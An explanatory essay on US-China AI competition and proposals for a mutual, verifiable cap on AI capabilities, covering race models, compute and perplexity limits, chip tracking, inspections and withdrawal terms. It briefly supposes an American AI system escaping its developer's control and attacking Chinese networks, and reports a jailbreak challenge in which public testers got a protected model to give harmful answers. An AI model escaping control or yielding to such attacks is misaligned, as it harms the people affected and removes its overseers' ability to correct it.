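*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive. By this measure, a state that pauses alone is always less secure. But racing leaves both states worse off only if ψ is greater than 1, meaning that a rival's capability reduces a state's security more than the same amount of its own capability adds. If ψ is smaller, racing leaves both worse off only if it also creates a large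 enough shared danger, such as loss of control.

### What formal race models add

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it knows how to make it safer, and a disaster harms both. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the one behind waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the one behind is fairly close, it uses the technology without waiting, to have a chance of winning. In that case, catching up reduces the danger.

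They also found that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the risk, or even increase it. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a technology, which has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, because a stronger version has a 20 percent chance. Safety research then cuts the stronger version's risk to 10 percent. If the state switches to it, the research has doubled the overall risk. Further improvements would eventually make the stronger version safer than the weak one.

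*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the claim about laggards. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Governments may behave differently, but the result suggests that only making people more cautious could miss part of the problem.

In Gan's two-country model, both states gain if they pause together, but each still does better to race if it expects the other to race. The model assumes that the states' relative positions stay the same during the pause. It therefore leaves out the objection that ended many naval talks, in which one side refused to freeze an unfavorable balance.

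### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting the two main beliefs behind the case for an American crash program: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

If China thought an American project would destroy its ability to retaliate, it would have good reason to attack the project first. If China could steal the technology, the United States would lose its lead. Gaining such a large advantage would probably also require very rapid progress, which is when AI would be hardest to control. Even if the United States won, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over other Americans, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

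This is a strong reply to people who want a race because they expect a decisive advantage. It has less force against a government that wants only a modest lead, which would alarm its rivals less. It also doesn't show that a state should stop alone. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States would have a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it built it. If it held back, it would expect a 20 percent chance that China would build it, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds it, but would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent.

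### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A missile with ten warheads had no civilian use, so a state that gave up MIRVs gave up only military power. AI has uses throughout the economy, so a country that accepted a broad limit could give up much more than the weapons the limit prevented. It would give up less by limiting narrower capabilities, but general research might still produce the same weapons.

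Private companies also do most of the work of developing advanced AI, whereas Pentagon officials decided in the 1960s whether to build MIRVs. A government that wanted to slow AI would have to restrain companies that are competing with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses scientists in every field. In the model, they take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that limits the share of their computing power spent on making AI more capable. The size of the gap depends on Gan's assumptions, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

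Rival states may not care whether a company or a government owns the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as part of American state power. A company trying to beat its competitors could therefore frighten a foreign government without meaning to.

AI's military effect is also much less certain than MIRVs' was. Planners had a formula for estimating how many silos a warhead would destroy, even if they got its accuracy wrong, but they have none for the effects of a future AI system. AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did, so a limit could be out of date by the time negotiators agreed on it.

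Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies are very different. It provides concepts for thinking about deterrence and stability, and it can help people avoid approaches that failed. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it thought the plan would preserve American dominance. The history of such ambitious proposals can also make people more willing to consider bold ideas for AI.

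Comparing AI with nuclear weapons cannot show that copying a nuclear treaty or agency would work for AI. Hatz reviewed only works that drew on nuclear history for lessons about AI, so her review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether it is the best one available. She reports that scholars generally reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI has so many nonmilitary uses.

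### Keeping the lead and promising restraint

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could give its rivals less reason to start a preventive war without giving up powerful AI. The United States would try to convince them that it would not use AI to threaten their survival.

A government's promise not to use advanced AI to dominate its rivals might not be enough to reassure them. A government that seems peaceful today could change its mind once it had overwhelming power, or voters could replace it. Rivals would also know that an aggressive government would make the same promise while it waited for its advantage, then break it if it expected to gain more from domination than it would lose in reputation.

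Spending money to show good intentions would not help much either, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war. Patell and Guest see more promise in placing valuable assets in escrow, where the United States would lose them if it broke its commitment. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and states have little experience with such arrangements.

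The United States could also build AI systems that refused to help attack other countries' sovereignty, but developers cannot yet make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would need to check that nobody had altered the systems or hidden other systems, and that the systems would not help build successors without the same limits. Even harmless-looking research by AI could lead to new weapons.

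Partial reassurance may still prevent an attack. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use that advantage to dominate others. The rival puts the overall chance of domination at 64 percent, which is above the 50 percent threshold for attacking in the earlier example. If American measures persuaded it to lower the second figure to 60 percent, the overall chance would fall to 48 percent, and it would no longer attack.

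Such reassurance would reduce only the fear of how the United States might use AI. Even if China were sure that Washington would never use superintelligence against it, China could still worry that American developers would lose control of the technology.

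## What would a mutual limit on AI capabilities require?

If neither the United States nor China built superintelligence, neither would have to fear what the other might do with it or that the other might lose control of it. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit it. To agree on a limit, they would have to decide what to count, how to check it, how a member could leave and when the limit would begin.

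### What to count

Ideally a treaty would limit what AI systems can do. But nobody can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterward might be too late. Some researchers therefore propose limiting the computation used for training.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and think superintelligence built with current methods could kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join. The treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

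| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |
| More than 10²³, to improve a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The cap is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and because they expected developers to get more capability from each operation over time.

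The main weakness of such a cap is that better algorithms allow more capable models to be trained with the same computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty, so the two works are not independent. The table shows, in multiples of the cap, how much computation it would have taken when the treaty began to match a model trained at the cap some years later. The middle column uses an arbitrary rate between 3-fold and 60-fold.

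| Years since the treaty began | 3-fold progress a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 27 | 1,000 | 216,000 |

Even at the slowest rate, developers who obeyed the cap could be building much more capable systems within three years. Similarly, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers while the number of warheads multiplied.

The members could lower the cap to keep up. If progress is 3-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10²² operations after four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, could do that much training in nine days and cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then have to watch small businesses and universities as well as giant data centers.

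To avoid this, the draft also restricts research on better training methods and better AI chips. Suppose the restrictions slowed progress from 3-fold to 1.2-fold a year. After five years, a model trained at the cap would match one that had originally needed 2.5 times as much computation, instead of 243 times. But governments would have to forbid part of an academic field, and one leak could undo much of the benefit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

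A training cap also doesn't count the computation used to run a model after training, and models can solve harder problems if they run for longer on each one. Barnett thinks dangerous amounts of this computation might still require large clusters of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different measure, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

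To calculate it, a tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, a model that gives one word a probability of 1/2 and another a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on those two words. Its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

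Unlike a cap on computation, a limit on perplexity would also count improvements from better algorithms. Developers can estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller models before training it, so they could avoid crossing the limit by accident.

On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For instance, a company could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at writing software.

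Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. The objection is serious because companies already know how to use reinforcement learning, which the limit would permit. A limit might work better if it combined perplexity with a cap on computation, since Scher and colleagues' cap also covers reinforcement learning.

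An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their development in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned at the time that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but no other country did, they thought another country would catch up in a couple of years.

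### How to find the chips

Satellite photographs of a data center and its power lines cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one. Checking compliance with the draft treaty would therefore take several steps, most of them on the ground.

Each country would start by finding its own chips. Within 120 days, it would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared data center and register the chips' locations and serial numbers. Large data centers could stay in place under their present owners. Other members would compare the register with sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers.

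Scher and colleagues expect large clusters to be much easier to find than small ones. The table lists their estimates alongside the time each cluster would need for two illegal training runs, one just over the cap and one a hundred times larger. The times assume the chips run as efficiently as in the researchers' example.

| H100s in the cluster | How easy it is to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
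|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services can probably find it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Smaller clusters may be quite difficult to find | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Exempt from monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |

A cheater with a thousand hidden H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, could break the cap in less than two weeks. The larger run would take three years, and someone might reveal the secret by then. This is a good argument for a low cap, because a cheater could exceed it somewhat without building anything very dangerous. Better algorithms would gradually use up that margin.

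A cheater might also connect many small clusters over the internet. A thousand exempt clusters would together have 16,000 chips, enough to finish the larger run in about ten weeks if the connections did not slow them down. The draft bans such networks, and Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic they would produce. He admits that a competent government might be able to disguise that traffic.

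New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip and follow it to a declared data center. But they would also need access to factories in China, which is building its own supply chain, and to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

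None of this would find chips that smugglers had already moved without leaving records. Governments may also refuse to declare chips at military sites, and those that expect a treaty have a reason to stockpile chips before it takes effect.

### How to check what the chips are doing

Inspectors would next have to make sure that declared chips were not training illegal models. They could get some evidence from outside the building by measuring its electricity use, heat and network traffic. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did, so slow cables would allow chips to run a finished model but not to train one.

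For better evidence, an operator could declare everything its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a random sample of the work and compare the results. Suppose a country uses 5 percent of its chip time for secret training and hides it with false declarations. If a rerun always exposes a false declaration, 50 random checks would catch the country about 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). In practice the country would try to make false declarations that survived a rerun, so the real chance would be lower.

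Engineers could also build monitoring into the chips, which would reduce the need for inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimated that reliable versions were two to five years away. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that these tools still had to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Until then, the treaty would have to rely on inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the members trusted neither, they could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it, but would lose the use of their existing AI.

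If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, but would face no more than 20 such inspections a year. The draft requires every member of the treaty's Executive Council to approve each inspection, and the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could block action on complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention. The country whose request was blocked would still learn something from the refusal, and could still use its spies.

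Research would be the hardest part to check because it can take place in any office. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to improve the most advanced AI, so inspectors could interview them regularly. A government would also struggle to recruit many of them for a secret project unnoticed. Interviewing researchers would become far less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

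### What inspectors would learn

Coe and Vaynman argued that rivals often reject inspections because inspectors would learn too much, and both governments would have much to hide about their AI. A full register of chips would show where each country's armed forces and intelligence agencies kept their computers, which would help anyone planning an attack. The draft treaty explicitly allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a project that violates it, and one purpose of gathering chips in known places is to make them easier to disable.

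For a training run that needed approval, a developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and data. The treaty's technical body would share what it learned with both the American and Chinese governments. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, and the technical body would log their access to the data. These rules would make files harder to copy, but they would not stop an expert from remembering a good idea.

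The risk to trade secrets may be smaller than it sounds. Developers would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list for these runs, so inspectors would see little that was new unless somebody was cheating. Military data centers are a harder problem. The draft lets inspectors use more automated equipment and make fewer visits there, which protects secrets but also makes those sites the most attractive places to cheat.

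An AI equivalent of the INF Treaty's factory sensor would show that a chip was not training an illegal model and reveal nothing else. Nobody has yet built one that both governments could trust.

### How to leave

Notice periods in the agreements that Finke surveyed ranged from three months for the biological weapons ban to two years for the Washington Naval Treaty. Withdrawal has sometimes caused disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and others still do not recognize its departure.

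An AI treaty would also need a way to end if it succeeded. Finke imagines members raising the computation cap in steps as AI became safer, but a good test of safety is hard to write. Members could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the treaty to continue might cause an accident. They could also ask a council of experts, but the experts and the governments might disagree about the risks.

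They could also require a model that resisted all attempts to misuse it. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends that governments adopt the limit first and work out the conditions for relaxing it later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organization would propose those conditions. If the members could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. One drawback of a fixed end date is that companies could spend the last year preparing for a rush of new training.

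Under Finke's proposal, a member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data center. The fastest a large AI data center has been built so far is about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. The fastest planned one-gigawatt data center, which would draw about the output of a nuclear reactor, will take 12 months. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a right to withdraw.

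His reasoning works for an outsider that has to build something first, but less well between the United States and China, which already have large data centers. A country leaving the ABM Treaty would have needed years to build a nationwide defense, but a member leaving an AI treaty could start training the day its obligations ended. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish a training run a hundred times larger than the cap in 12 days.

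Scher and colleagues recognize this problem and would make leaving much harder. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, give up or destroy all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Neither superpower seems likely to do this, especially if it was leaving because it felt threatened. Under the draft, the other members could attack a former member that tried to build superintelligence, but attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

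Other arrangements would not depend on a departing country's cooperation. Each side could install switches that let it permanently disable the other's chips, or members could keep their chips in a third country. Chips could also be built to stop working without regular permission from several governments. These methods would lengthen breakout time, but each would give a rival control over computers that hospitals and banks might depend on. Hackers would also have a strong reason to attack the switches.

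### When to agree

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to limit AI if they wait too long. His main reason is that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model, but only a few to run it. Inspectors can concentrate on large data centers until someone trains a dangerous model, but after that they also have to worry about every small cluster that might hold a copy.

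A limit would have to take effect before a model is trained, because nobody knows how to prove afterward that every copy has been deleted. The files for the largest freely available models total around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during normal training. A ban on MIRVs had a similar deadline, the end of flight tests, but even after that inspectors could have opened a missile and counted the warheads.

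Some of the other changes Barnett worries about would be easier to reverse. Governments that refuse inspections today could change their minds, and engineers could fix a monitoring system that someone had learned to fool. He thinks it would be difficult to gather up chips once they had spread widely, and almost impossible to make people forget a better algorithm. These are his judgments, and he does not estimate when any of the changes would become decisive. He thinks nobody can, which is why he wants governments to act early.

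Uncertainty also gives governments a reason to wait, because an early limit might restrict the wrong thing. A treaty written a few years ago might have capped only training, just before developers learned to improve models by running them for longer. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft relies on AI continuing to need large amounts of computation. A cap set too low would also block safe, useful systems. Leaders who concluded that the rules were arbitrary might be less willing to accept better ones later.

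An early limit could also preserve one country's lead. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country could keep using the models it had when the treaty began, so the United States would keep the better ones and China could not train models to match them. Germany refused a naval holiday before 1914 because of a similar disadvantage. Some Americans might object to the treaty because it would stop their companies from extending the lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among its drawbacks. The United States could offer China access to its best existing models in return, but both governments would have to consider the trade fair.

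These objections are stronger against fixing a cap now than against preparing for one. Barnett's own recommendations stop short of a cap. He wants governments to track chips, pay for better monitoring tools, require companies to report what their models can do, and exchange information about large data centers. These steps would be useful under almost any later agreement and cost much less than a halt. But Barnett also wants to keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries, which China would probably see as a way to keep it dependent on foreign suppliers.

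### Where governments stand

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Afterward, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the talks to AI that surpasses people. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from the Chinese side and reported that a round of talks would follow in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

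An incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI system escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese networks. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

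Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). These guardrails would affect how developers test and supervise AI without capping its capabilities.

After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described this as a rule that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. The new rule could make a crisis less dangerous, but it would be very hard to verify because the same weapon could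 work with or without a person's approval. It would also restrict how armed forces use AI while letting both countries keep making it more capable.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump had told reporters in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made strong joint action very difficult.

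The United States has meanwhile tightened its controls on chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centers are outside China. The rule may slow Chinese developers, but it is not mutual restraint, since the United States accepts no limit in return.

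The controls could make a later agreement harder to verify. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors will no longer be able to track most of the world's new AI chips through a few foreign companies.

The dialogue and the incident channel resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan for building up to their treaty. Under that plan, the two governments would next tell each other where their large data centers are and give notice of major training runs, and only then negotiate a cap. Neither government has announced that it will share this information. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
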